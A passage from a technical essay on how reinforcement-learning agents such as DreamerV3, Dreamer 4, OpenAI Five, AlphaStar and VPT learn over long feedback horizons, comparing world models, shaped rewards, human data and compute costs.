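EfficientZero came close to DQN's scores with 1/500 of the data, but its results were uneven across games. It beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games, and more than a quarter of its mean score comes from Breakout, where it scored about 14 times the human level. In Private Eye, it scored 97 points, while the human scored 69,571.

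MuZero did worse than SPR on the same data, so a world model alone was not enough. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and the policy. EfficientZero also compares the predicted next state with its encoding of the next real image, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step instead of one reward. Without this comparison, EfficientZero's mean score fell to 88 per cent and its median to 34 per cent.

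EfficientZero also reduces the effect of compounding errors by predicting the total reward over several steps. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict the exact step at which a player will miss the ball, but easy to predict that the player will miss it soon. When the researchers replaced this total with a prediction for each step, the median fell to 55 per cent.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) then matched EfficientZero's performance on the same amount of data with BBF, an agent that uses neither search nor imagined rollouts. BBF has a larger network than earlier agents of its kind and trains on each piece of experience many times. It also combines two techniques for shortening the horizon. After each partial reset of the network, it starts with 10-step returns and a discount factor of γ = 0.97, then gradually changes to 3-step returns and γ =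 0.997. This worked better than keeping either setting fixed.

BBF builds on SPR, which trains its network to predict its own representations of later observations, much as EfficientZero does. Much of the data saving may therefore come from learning to predict what happens next rather than from practising on those predictions. DreamerV3's results also suggest this, since its performance depended more on learning to reconstruct images than on learning to predict rewards and values.

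*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) shows that one model can serve all 26 games in Atari 100k. It reports a score of 110.4 per cent of the human level, about the same as its main baseline, STORM, which uses 26 separate models that together take up twice as much storage.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground. In each episode, DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items along the way. It trained for 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second, though the paper gives about 100 days.

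All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, while none of the agents trained with three other algorithms did. DreamerV3's average score at the end of training was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, but it found a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. All four algorithms received the same rewards for intermediate items, so these rewards don't explain DreamerV3's lead. However, the result doesn't show that DreamerV3 could have learned from a single reward at the end of the task.

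Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid players. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then practised in its world model. During tests, a fixed list of subtasks guided it towards the diamond.

| Agent | Recorded play | Results in hour-long episodes |
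|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 270,000 hours | sticks in 53% |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned to imitate | 2,541 hours or less | iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes. This rate isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4 per cent, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode and harder mouse and keyboard controls. The best evidence for simulated practice comes from comparing the same agent before and after it. Training in the world model raised the agent's success rates, especially for the harder items, and the agent obtained the items sooner.

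Dreamer 4 used 2,541 hours (about 106 days) of recordings, which is more total experience than DreamerV3 used. But it saved the agent's own trial and error, which matters more for a robot that could break something. Most of the recordings don't need to include the player's actions. With actions for only 100 hours, the world model achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another.

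*Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that its relational world model found diamonds within five million steps, a twentieth of the number DreamerV3 was originally given. No other model in the comparison, which included DreamerV3, did so. This is a large improvement if the tasks are equally difficult, but finding a first diamond takes much less skill than finding diamonds reliably.

### Simulating computers, experiments and robots

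A language model can act as a world model by predicting what a computer will print or how a website will respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects and Android phones. According to the paper, agents trained with it did better than agents trained only in real environments, because the simulation can be made to produce rare problems for them to practise on.

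A computer can run the accounting program's code exactly, so the program gains little from simulating that part. The slow part is the examiner's verdict. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine-learning research, where testing an idea requires running an experiment. Its method uses a language model to predict the results of proposed experiments from records of earlier ones. The method then runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted results and adds the outcomes to the records. These real tests help because the highest predictions are the most likely to be too high.

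Without enough checks, robot policies can succeed in a learned simulation but fail on the real robot. *WoVR+* (2026) describes this failure and notes that errors build up most on long tasks with several stages. One remedy, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is to keep updating the simulation with data from the latest policy's attempts, because a fixed simulation fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

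### Less experience can mean more computation

DreamerV3 trains on each real step in Minecraft about 32 times. If every replayed step starts a 15-step rollout, that makes 480 imagined steps for each real one, or 48 billion over the run. Imagined steps use fewer FLOP than processing images, but they still add to the total. Cotra's formula counts the computation the model performs, so a world model lowers the estimate only if it reduces the total computation for real and imagined steps.

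For agents without a world model, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) gives a formula for this trade-off:

data needed ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

Here σ is the number of training updates per real step, N is the size of the network, and the other letters are constants that depend on the task and the target score. Compute is proportional to σ × N × data. More updates reduce the data needed, but never below D_min. As a made-up example, suppose N is fixed and the data needed are 100 + 900/σ:

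| Updates per step | Data needed | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 90 | 110 | 9,900 |

Going from 1 update per step to 90 cuts the data needed by a factor of nine and multiplies the compute by ten. DreamerV3 shows a similar tradeoff: it needed fewer real steps with a larger model or more updates per step.

A method can reduce data use much more than compute, as BBF does compared with DQN. DQN makes one update every four steps, so its 50 million steps per game require 12.5 million updates. BBF makes eight updates per step, or 800,000 over its 100,000 steps. It uses 500 times less data than DQN but makes only about 16 times fewer updates, and each BBF update trains a much larger network.

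Agents limited to two hours of Atari play vary greatly in how much computing time they use. The times below come from Schwarzer and colleagues, Hafner and colleagues, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

| Agent | Use of the world model | GPU time per game |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | none | about 6 hours (A100) |
| EfficientZero | search | at least 4 times BBF's |
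| DreamerV3 | rollouts of short codes | 2.4 hours (A100) or 4 to 4.5 hours (RTX 3090) |
| DIAMOND | rollouts of generated images | 145 to 150 hours (RTX 3090) |

These agents didn't all reach the same score, so the table doesn't rank their efficiency. But EfficientZero and BBF performed about equally well, and EfficientZero, which uses a world model with search, took at least four times as much computing time. DIAMOND took more than 30 times as long as DreamerV3 on the same graphics card, although both had the same amount of real experience.

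A detailed simulation can also need more computing power than the environment it replaces. Dreamer 4 generates 21 images a second on one H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, so an hour of imagined Minecraft takes about an hour of that GPU's time, while the real game runs on a home computer. An earlier version of the design, which refined each image in 64 passes instead of 4, generated 0.8 images a second.

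The clearest published case of lower total compute is DreamerV3's Minecraft diamond run, which took about nine days on one GPU. OpenAI's VPT had found diamonds after nine days of reinforcement learning on 720 GPUs, but it used the harder mouse and keyboard controls and started from human recordings, so the 720-fold difference doesn't measure how much compute a world model saves. DreamerV3 also outscored MuZero on the standard Atari benchmark with a fraction of the compute. Both learn a world model, so that result favours DreamerV3's short rollouts over MuZero's search but doesn't compare either with a method that has no world model.

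A forecaster would need to compare the total compute used to reach the same score on the same task with and without a world model. Zheng and colleagues' scaling study can't provide this comparison, since they excluded agents with world models because planning adds to the compute per step.

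## Large training runs in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents that beat professional players at long video games without a learned world model. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, each combined several techniques for earlier feedback on a far larger scale than most controlled experiments. But each is a single system, and its developers could vary only a few parts, mostly in smaller runs. The results are therefore better evidence of what the combination achieved than of how much each technique saved.

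### Twenty thousand decisions and a list of rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the main building in the other team's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game takes about 45 minutes (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on a team, using copies of one network with about 159 million parameters. It acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game, while a game of Go has about 150 moves. The network learned through PPO, playing 80 per cent of its games against itself and the rest against earlier versions.

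A win earned every hero 5 points. The agent earned 6 points for destroying a barracks and 2.25 for an outer tower, and lost 1 when a hero died. Each unit of gold gained was worth 0.006 points, so gaining 833 gold at the start of a game was worth about as much to a hero as winning, before any sharing with teammates. The developers wrote this list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply here because, for example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after losing the gold.

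Three adjustments made the rewards more useful:

- The program subtracted the opponents' average reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.
- It multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, and without this correction the larger rewards near the end would have dominated training.
- It gave each hero a mixture of its own reward and the team's average. The team's share was 30 per cent at first, because a hero learns little about its own actions from a teammate's success, and rose to 100 per cent.

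The rewards didn't always encourage winning. At one stage, all five heroes crowded into one part of the map, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources elsewhere. Later, a developer found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero let it beat the unchanged version about 55 per cent of the time. The shaped reward was about the same for both versions, which may be why training hadn't produced the improvement.

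### From one minute to fourteen

The developers raised OpenAI Five's discount horizon from 60 to 840 seconds of game time during training. The table's last column shows how much a win 20 minutes away counts at each setting.

| Training run | Discount horizon | Weight of a win 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, first setting | 1 minute | practically none |
| Rerun (a second full run), first setting | 3 minutes | 0.1% |
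| Rerun, last setting | 6 minutes | 4% |
| OpenAI Five, last setting | 14 minutes | 24% |
| Small run with win-or-loss reward only | 1 hour | 72% |

In 2018, OpenAI described an earlier stage of this change using half-lives. A reward's half-life is the time after which it counts for half its value. The half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes during that run, whereas the longest in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second.

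Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, originally trained with a 3-minute horizon, using several different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns. They conclude that the algorithm could assign credit over such spans. The evidence is indirect, because a longer horizon also changes the agent's objective, giving more weight to wins and late towers relative to immediate gold.

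In another small run, they removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. The agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, which surprised them. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. (A gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80 per cent of the time.)

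Without the hand-designed rewards, the agent needed much more experience to reach a given rating. It coordinated fights well near the end of a game but played the opening less well, as one would expect if information spreads backwards from the final result. The run ended far below professional level, so it doesn't show how much experience the hand-designed rewards save in reaching that level.

### Did tactics make up for strategy?

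OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. The game was slightly simplified, with only 17 of the 117 heroes available, and hand-written rules determined which items it bought.

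Cotra put the horizon at about 2 minutes and the length of a game at about 20 minutes. She takes such results as evidence that an agent with a short horizon can play very well, because fast tactics make up for mediocre strategy.

Neither number fits the paper well. The horizon must have passed through 2 minutes as it rose, but it ended at 14 minutes. Berner and colleagues mention a 2-minute horizon only for a side network that predicted whether a hero would soon help to destroy a building. The 24 matches the paper lists against skilled human teams had a median length of about 28 minutes. One of the two games against OG did last 21 minutes, but the other took 38.

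The claim about tactics has better support, at least for the early versions. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of 250 milliseconds, and it saw all the available information at once, while a human player has to click through the map. Early in training, it sought large fights instead of gathering resources, so it won quickly when it got ahead and otherwise lost long games.

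The match list shows the same pattern. OpenAI Five won all 16 games that ended within 35 minutes, but only three of the eight longer ones. Nine of the short games ended when the humans surrendered, which exaggerates the contrast. But all five defeats came in August 2018. OpenAI Five later won two 48-minute games against a professional team, and by then it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. It is therefore fair to say that its strategy was mediocre when it lost at The International, but doubtful that this was still true when it beat OG.

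A rival explanation is that the value function carried information from much further ahead. At first, the developers trained only on finished games. A game could take two hours to run, and by then the policy had changed so much that the updates were often useless or harmful. They therefore had the program send data after every 34 seconds of play and let the value function estimate the rest of the return. With λ at 0.95, even rewards within those 34 seconds had little direct effect on actions more than a few seconds earlier. Almost everything the agent learned about consequences minutes away must have come through the value function.

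The network could also estimate its chance of winning long before a game ended, using a separate output. This output trained on its own later predictions, except in the last segment of each game, where it trained on the result. In a 45-minute game, information about the result therefore had to pass back through about 80 segments to reach the earliest predictions. Berner and colleagues report that the predictions nevertheless became fairly well calibrated. About 18 minutes into the first game against OG, with 20 minutes still to play, the network predicted a 95 per cent chance of winning.

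These explanations are compatible. The value function predicts discounted rewards, so it contains little information about events that γ discounts almost to zero. But destroying a tower three minutes from now makes a win in 20 minutes more likely, and the hand-designed rewards included one for destroying towers. The developers' knowledge of strategy therefore let the agent work towards outcomes beyond its discount horizon. This helped because Dota 2 players know which intermediate gains tend to lead to a win.

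### How much experience OpenAI Five needed

After OpenAI Five beat OG, the developers trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings. This run, called Rerun, took two months, and the agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun's horizon never exceeded 6 minutes, so the longest horizon used in the original run wasn't necessary for this level of play. Rerun is the better guide to how much compute such an agent needs, because the original run included many changes to the game and the network.

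| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for updating the network | 6.7e22 FLOP | 1.3e22 FLOP |
| Experience, in years of play | about 30,000 to 90,000 | about 7,500 |

The years of play are estimated from the number of updates and the batch size, and the range for OpenAI Five is wide because its batch size varied. OpenAI Five also reused some of its data, so its distinct experience may be lower. Counting the five heroes separately would multiply every figure by five. The paper gives no total in years, so any figure in subjective years, including Cotra's, depends on such choices. A professional who has played eight hours a day for ten years has about 3.3 years of play, less than 1/2,000 of Rerun's total.

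The FLOP figures cover only updates to the network, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost. Choosing actions during the games took another 30 per cent, running the games took 30 per cent, and the rest was overhead. A forecast that counts only the FLOP used for updates would therefore miss most of the cost of such a run.

One can also solve Cotra's formula for the value of H that fits Rerun. With the constants from her video-game example, a network of this size needs about 6.2 billion data points. Dividing Rerun's experience by that number gives an H of about 38 seconds of play, or just over 3 minutes if the heroes count separately. Both are far shorter than a game, and her 2 minutes lies between them. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the estimate is very sensitive to α, the exponent that links data to model size. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut H to less than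 a sixth of its value, and Hilton and colleagues' measurements on one-against-one Dota imply an α nearer 0.3.

### AlphaStar's undiscounted reward

StarCraft II is usually a game for two players, who gather resources, build an army and try to destroy each other's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes games that last about ten minutes and involve thousands of actions. The paper's agent, AlphaStar, received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount, because the researchers wanted the reward to reflect the goal of winning. Its discount horizon was therefore the whole game, so AlphaStar is not an example of strong play with a short reward horizon.

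AlphaStar could still learn before a game ended. A value function trained by temporal-difference learning predicted the result. To train the policy, Vinyals and colleagues added a rule called the upgoing policy update. The rule judges an action by what actually happened afterward for as long as the next actions are at least as good as the value function predicted. At the first worse action, it uses the prediction instead. If AlphaStar makes a strong attack and then loses its army through a mistake, the strong attack still gets credit. In the accounting project, the same rule could keep a mistake in edit 212 from reducing the credit for the 211 good edits before it, provided that the value function's prediction fell after the mistake.

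The researchers tested these parts by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. The basic policy-gradient method won 49 per cent of games. Adding temporal-difference learning raised this to 73 per cent, and then adding the upgoing update raised it to 82. The quality of the value function mattered even more. During training, it used information about the opponent's hidden units that the policy did not have. Without this information, the win rate fell from 82 to 22 per cent.

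That result supports, at least by analogy, the rival explanation for OpenAI Five, which is that late rewards are much easier to learn from when something can judge the position accurately before they arrive. For real projects, it suggests giving the value function information during training that the policy will lack later, such as the examiner's hidden tests.

StarCraft also offers some evidence on tactics. The researchers limited AlphaStar to 22 actions per five seconds so that it couldn't win by superhuman speed. In a simplified version of the training, halving this limit lowered its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) only from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145, so tactics clearly matter. Doubling the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411, so greater speed did not substitute for strategy. The researchers suggest that an agent with more actions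 may spend its training refining small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

### What human games contributed

Before learning by trial and error, AlphaStar learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. At ten minutes each, these games amount to about 18 years of play. It then imitated 16,000 wins by very strong players, which raised its win rate against the game's toughest ordinary computer opponent from 87 to 96 per cent in one match-up. Imitation alone placed it above 84 per cent of human players.

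Human games continued to guide AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the imitation policy. In some games, it also received extra rewards for following a human strategy, such as the order in which a player had built the first 20 buildings and units. These rewards were meant to help it explore strategies that it would struggle to discover by itself. For example, an agent that can fight only on the ground will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random changes are very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions that would make aircraft worthwhile.

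The researchers tested the contribution of human data in shorter runs on one map:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418, so the agent without human data had barely learned to play. Starting from imitation was not enough either. Most of the later improvement came from keeping the agent close to human play while it learned. But these runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what the learning program for each full agent processed, so they don't show that human data is necessary. They also don't show that human data shortened the feedback horizon, since it may have helped mainly with exploration.

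### Opponents chosen for their difficulty

An agent that trains only against itself may forget how to beat older strategies. In the shorter runs, AlphaStar reached a rating of 1,519 with self-play alone, but its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 per cent. Mixing in games against past versions, especially those that often beat it, raised that average to 71 per cent.

The full system was a league of 12 agents that trained at the same time. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, tried to beat every opponent. The other nine looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. As the agents improved, the league kept frozen copies of them as opponents, almost 900 in all. In the shorter tests, adding the agents that look for weaknesses raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

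Choosing evenly matched opponents also makes each final result more informative. If an agent has a probability x of winning, the variance of the result is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5. Some of AlphaStar's training used this expression to choose opponents, which favoured evenly matched games. The agent therefore played fewer games against opponents that it was almost certain to beat or lose to, although the result of each game came no sooner.

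Training took 44 days. Based on the speed of the learning program and the average time between observations, each agent played for an estimated 1,100 years, and the whole league for about 13,000. Each agent therefore had over 300 times the experience of the hypothetical professional, not counting the human recordings. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the European server.

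Those matches may not have exposed weaknesses, because AlphaStar played anonymously and opponents couldn't study it and adapt. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't measure how easily someone could exploit it in repeated play. OpenAI Five, which the public could challenge openly for four days, lost 42 games to 29 teams. A preliminary version of AlphaStar had won all ten games in two series against professionals in December 2018, but it had fewer limits on its actions and could see beyond the part of the map on screen. A prototype with a restricted view then lost to one of those professionals. The final version accepted the restricted view and tighter limits on its speed, and learned all three races instead of one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents this as a much greater challenge than the earlier matches.

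### What the games provided

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar mastered long games, but neither learned from final results alone. OpenAI Five had frequent rewards and almost no human gameplay data, while AlphaStar had a late reward and nearly a million human games. A small Dota 2 run with only a win-or-loss reward and a StarCraft run without human data came closest to learning without frequent rewards or human data. The Dota 2 agent learned to beat a simple program, but the StarCraft agent lost even to an easy one. The games, algorithms and amounts of training differ too much to show why the results differed.

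Self-play also let agents learn even when every attempt was poor. One side wins every Dota 2 game, so even two very weak agents produce a useful comparison. For the accounting software, the examiner could choose the better of two failed programs, but would need to know which was closer to working.

OpenAI had expected to need new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning for Dota 2, and was surprised to find that it mainly needed scale. It reached that scale by running many games at once on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores, with each game running at about half normal speed. AlphaStar's league also ran games in parallel, with 16,000 matches at a time for each of its 12 agents. Rerun's 7,500 years of play would be enough time for about 650,000 accounting projects of a hundred hours each. A data centre might be able to run that many coding attempts in parallel, since code is easy to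 copy and test, but it couldn't run that many companies in parallel, because their customers and competitors can't be copied.

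## Human data in place of trial and error

Nobody can copy a company's customers and competitors to run it thousands of times, but people have run many companies, and some wrote down what happened. A language model starts its training on text that includes such records. In this stage, called pretraining, it predicts each token before seeing it.

### Old results, immediate feedback

Suppose a programmer's blog contains the sentence "We hard-coded the tax rates, and the following April the software failed." Before the last word, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "failed" a probability of 0.25, its loss is −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits, and training immediately makes "failed" more probable after similar text. The model's feedback horizon is a single token, even though the programmer waited months to find out that hard-coded tax rates cause trouble.

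Text can also reflect the results of tests it doesn't describe. People mostly keep and publish programs that work, so a model that learns to predict published accounting software is imitating code that has already passed many tests. The model benefits from those tests without having to wait a hundred hours for its own work to be tested.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) quantifies the difference between learning by prediction and learning by trial and error. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a token at the start of pretraining. By the end, the model can predict much of each token from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information.

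A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is highest when p is 0.5.

| Feedback | Information, at most |
|---|---|
| One token, start of pretraining | 16 bits |
| One token, end of pretraining | about 3 bits |
| One attempt, passes 50% of the time | 1 bit |
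| One attempt, passes 15.6% of the time | 0.62 bits |
| One attempt, passes 0.1% of the time | 0.01 bits |

Ord assumes that the reasoning models of late 2024 wrote at least 10,000 tokens per attempt. Predicting that many tokens of text would give a model about 30,000 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from learning whether its attempt succeeded. For the longest software tasks of 2025, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which raises the ratio to about three million to one.

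Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less. Partial marks could raise the amount of information per attempt, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. The bits also differ in value, because whether the accounting software works matters for every accounting project, and almost nothing depends on the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

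DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that a bit of feedback on a model's own answers can be worth much more than a bit of ordinary text. Its training run raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The run had about 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on its answers contained at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, that is as much information as 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, or about a dozen novels. Training on a dozen more novels would be very unlikely to improve the score that much.

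*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation that it labels speculative. Almost all the bits in pretraining concern tokens irrelevant to any particular task, and the parameter changes they cause act as noise for that task. The few bits in a verdict all concern success. The essay compares this to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which also reduces noise and suddenly improves the model within hundreds or thousands of steps. The lower learning rate makes the model slightly better at everything, whereas reinforcement learning makes it much better at the tasks that earn rewards.

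The essay also makes a comparison that counts against measuring training in bits per token. An engineer can train a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. This gives feedback as dense as pretraining's, on exactly the right task, but according to the essay it works less well than the policy gradient. The essay cites no experiments for this claim, which is better treated as a practitioner's report than as a measurement.

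Irrelevant text can explain only part of the gap. If one token in a thousand matters for writing accounting software, 10,000 tokens of text still contain about 30 useful bits, compared with one bit from a verdict. *How Can LLM RL Work* concludes that, because trial and error provides so little information, it can finish a skill that pretraining has nearly taught but can't teach a language from scratch. Engineers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles the later tasks, such as records of agents using software. Mid-training makes the first successes more frequent and leaves less for trial and error to change.

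The shortage of information per token may also grow as training continues. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. It finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer typically took 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. A constant shortage can't explain this, because it would multiply the compute needed by the same factor at every level of performance. Longer attempts could explain some of it. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps completed, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

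### Small errors in a long imitation

A model that predicts what an expert does next can also act, by doing what it predicts. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and its classic problem is that errors compound. Suppose the accounting program copies a good programmer except for one edit in 10,000, and after its first mistake it gets every edit wrong because the code is unlike anything in its recordings. Over H edits, it gets about H²/20,000 wrong on average, which is half an edit if H is 100 but about 50 edits if H is 1,000. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, even in a problem with only three states.

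The usual remedy, as in on-policy distillation, is to let the learner act and have the expert say what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. This works well if a single mistake does little harm, but it needs an expert who is available throughout training, and the people who wrote most of the text on the internet aren't available.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation from recordings is less fragile than this suggests. Their learner picks the policy that gives the recordings the highest total log-probability, the same objective that language models use in pretraining. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

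8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recordings and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4 per cent of the maximum reward, whether an attempt takes a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

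The proof is based on whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both see the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement during an attempt is the same whichever is in control. Training the learner to match the recordings keeps that chance small, and an attempt with no disagreement earns the same reward the expert would have earned. In the accounting example, the error rate can't stay at one edit in 10,000 as projects get longer, because the same number of longer recordings contains more edits to learn from, which makes mistakes per edit rarer.

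The result depends on several conditions:

- The total reward must have a fixed maximum. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to H, which is still much better than H².
- The same rule must apply throughout the task. If the learner needs a separate rule for every step, the loss gains another factor of H.
- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.

If the expert's choices vary, as people's do, the bound still contains no H when the total reward is capped. However, the error shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many recordings.

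Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. In a simulated walking task, with the reward rescaled so that length didn't affect it, the loss was the same for short and long walks. In the Atari game BeamRider, the loss was slightly smaller for longer games. But when the task was to close a sequence of nested brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length. Longer sequences seem to need a more complicated expert, and longer software projects probably do too.

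Like the horizon-free theorems for trial and error, this one measures data in attempts, so longer tasks still require more recorded steps. Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the number of recordings needed doesn't fall as the task gets longer, even for algorithms that can question the expert. Long tasks can therefore need more data than short ones even with feedback at every token, and in the worst case the amount grows in proportion to length, as it does with Cotra's multiplier.

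The hardest condition to satisfy is that one of the learner's candidates must match the expert. A programmer may change a tax calculation after a phone call with the client, and no model can reproduce that decision from the code alone. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies learners whose candidates all fall short of the expert. It proves that under next-token prediction, the ratio of the learner's error to the best candidate's error grows with the sequence length H. A modified version of next-token prediction keeps this growth roughly proportional to H, but no objective of this type can do better. Other methods could in principle avoid the growth, but they would need more computation. Compounding error is therefore a real problem for a model that can't fully match its experts, although a smaller one if the best candidate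 is already very good.

### Eight years of Minecraft videos

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tested what human recordings add to trial and error. Their agent played Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, choosing 20 actions a second. To get one piece of wood, it had to hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row while facing a tree. If it had a 50% chance of pressing the button at each action, it would succeed about once in 10^18 tries.

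The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online and kept 70,000 hours after removing unsuitable footage. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for 1,962 hours with their keys recorded. They used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and it identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do, because the later frames show what happened next. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of paid play would have been enough.

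A larger network then learned to predict the actions in all 70,000 hours, which took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The comparison with DreamerV3 counts those nine days as reinforcement learning, although the network was learning by imitation. The resulting agent could chop down trees and occasionally build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 actions. It made 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

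Baker and colleagues then trained agents by trial and error to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agents earned a reward for each item they obtained on the way. Each run lasted about 1.3 million episodes and used a version of the network with 248 million parameters.

| Starting point | Result of trial and error |
|---|---|
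| Random network | Almost no reward; never learned to collect wood reliably |
| Imitation of all the videos | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron |
| The same, then more imitation of videos from the start of a game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | Stalled after 100,000 episodes with simple wooden items |

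People with the same goal and ten-minute limit made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent.

The experiment doesn't show how much trial and error the videos saved, because the agent trained without them never succeeded. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback horizon. All the agents received the same intermediate rewards, so the videos helped mainly by leading the agent to its first successes. The penalty for departing from human play, which AlphaStar also used, kept the agent from forgetting skills it needed only later in the game.

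The extra videos in the most successful run were a subset of those the network had already seen. After imitating them again, the network showed no new behavior, but it made crafting tables 2.5 times as often and wooden planks six times as often. This increase was enough for trial and error to get from furnaces to diamonds.

Two 2025 experiments, Dreamer 4 and Kobayashi and colleagues' work on skill discovery, also started from recordings. In both, the agent did better after further training than after imitation alone. Neither study trained the same agent without recordings, so the 2022 experiment remains the cleaner comparison.

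### Mostly short, with a little long

If human data can teach most of a skill with immediate feedback, training may need only a small number of long attempts at the end. Cotra's formula shows how little compute these could take. A model with 3e14 parameters, her central figure, needs about 6.5e14 data points. Suppose each data point is one subjective second long, and training then adds 5.3 million long attempts, as many as R1-Zero made.

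| Length of each long attempt | Experience added to pretraining |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 26% |

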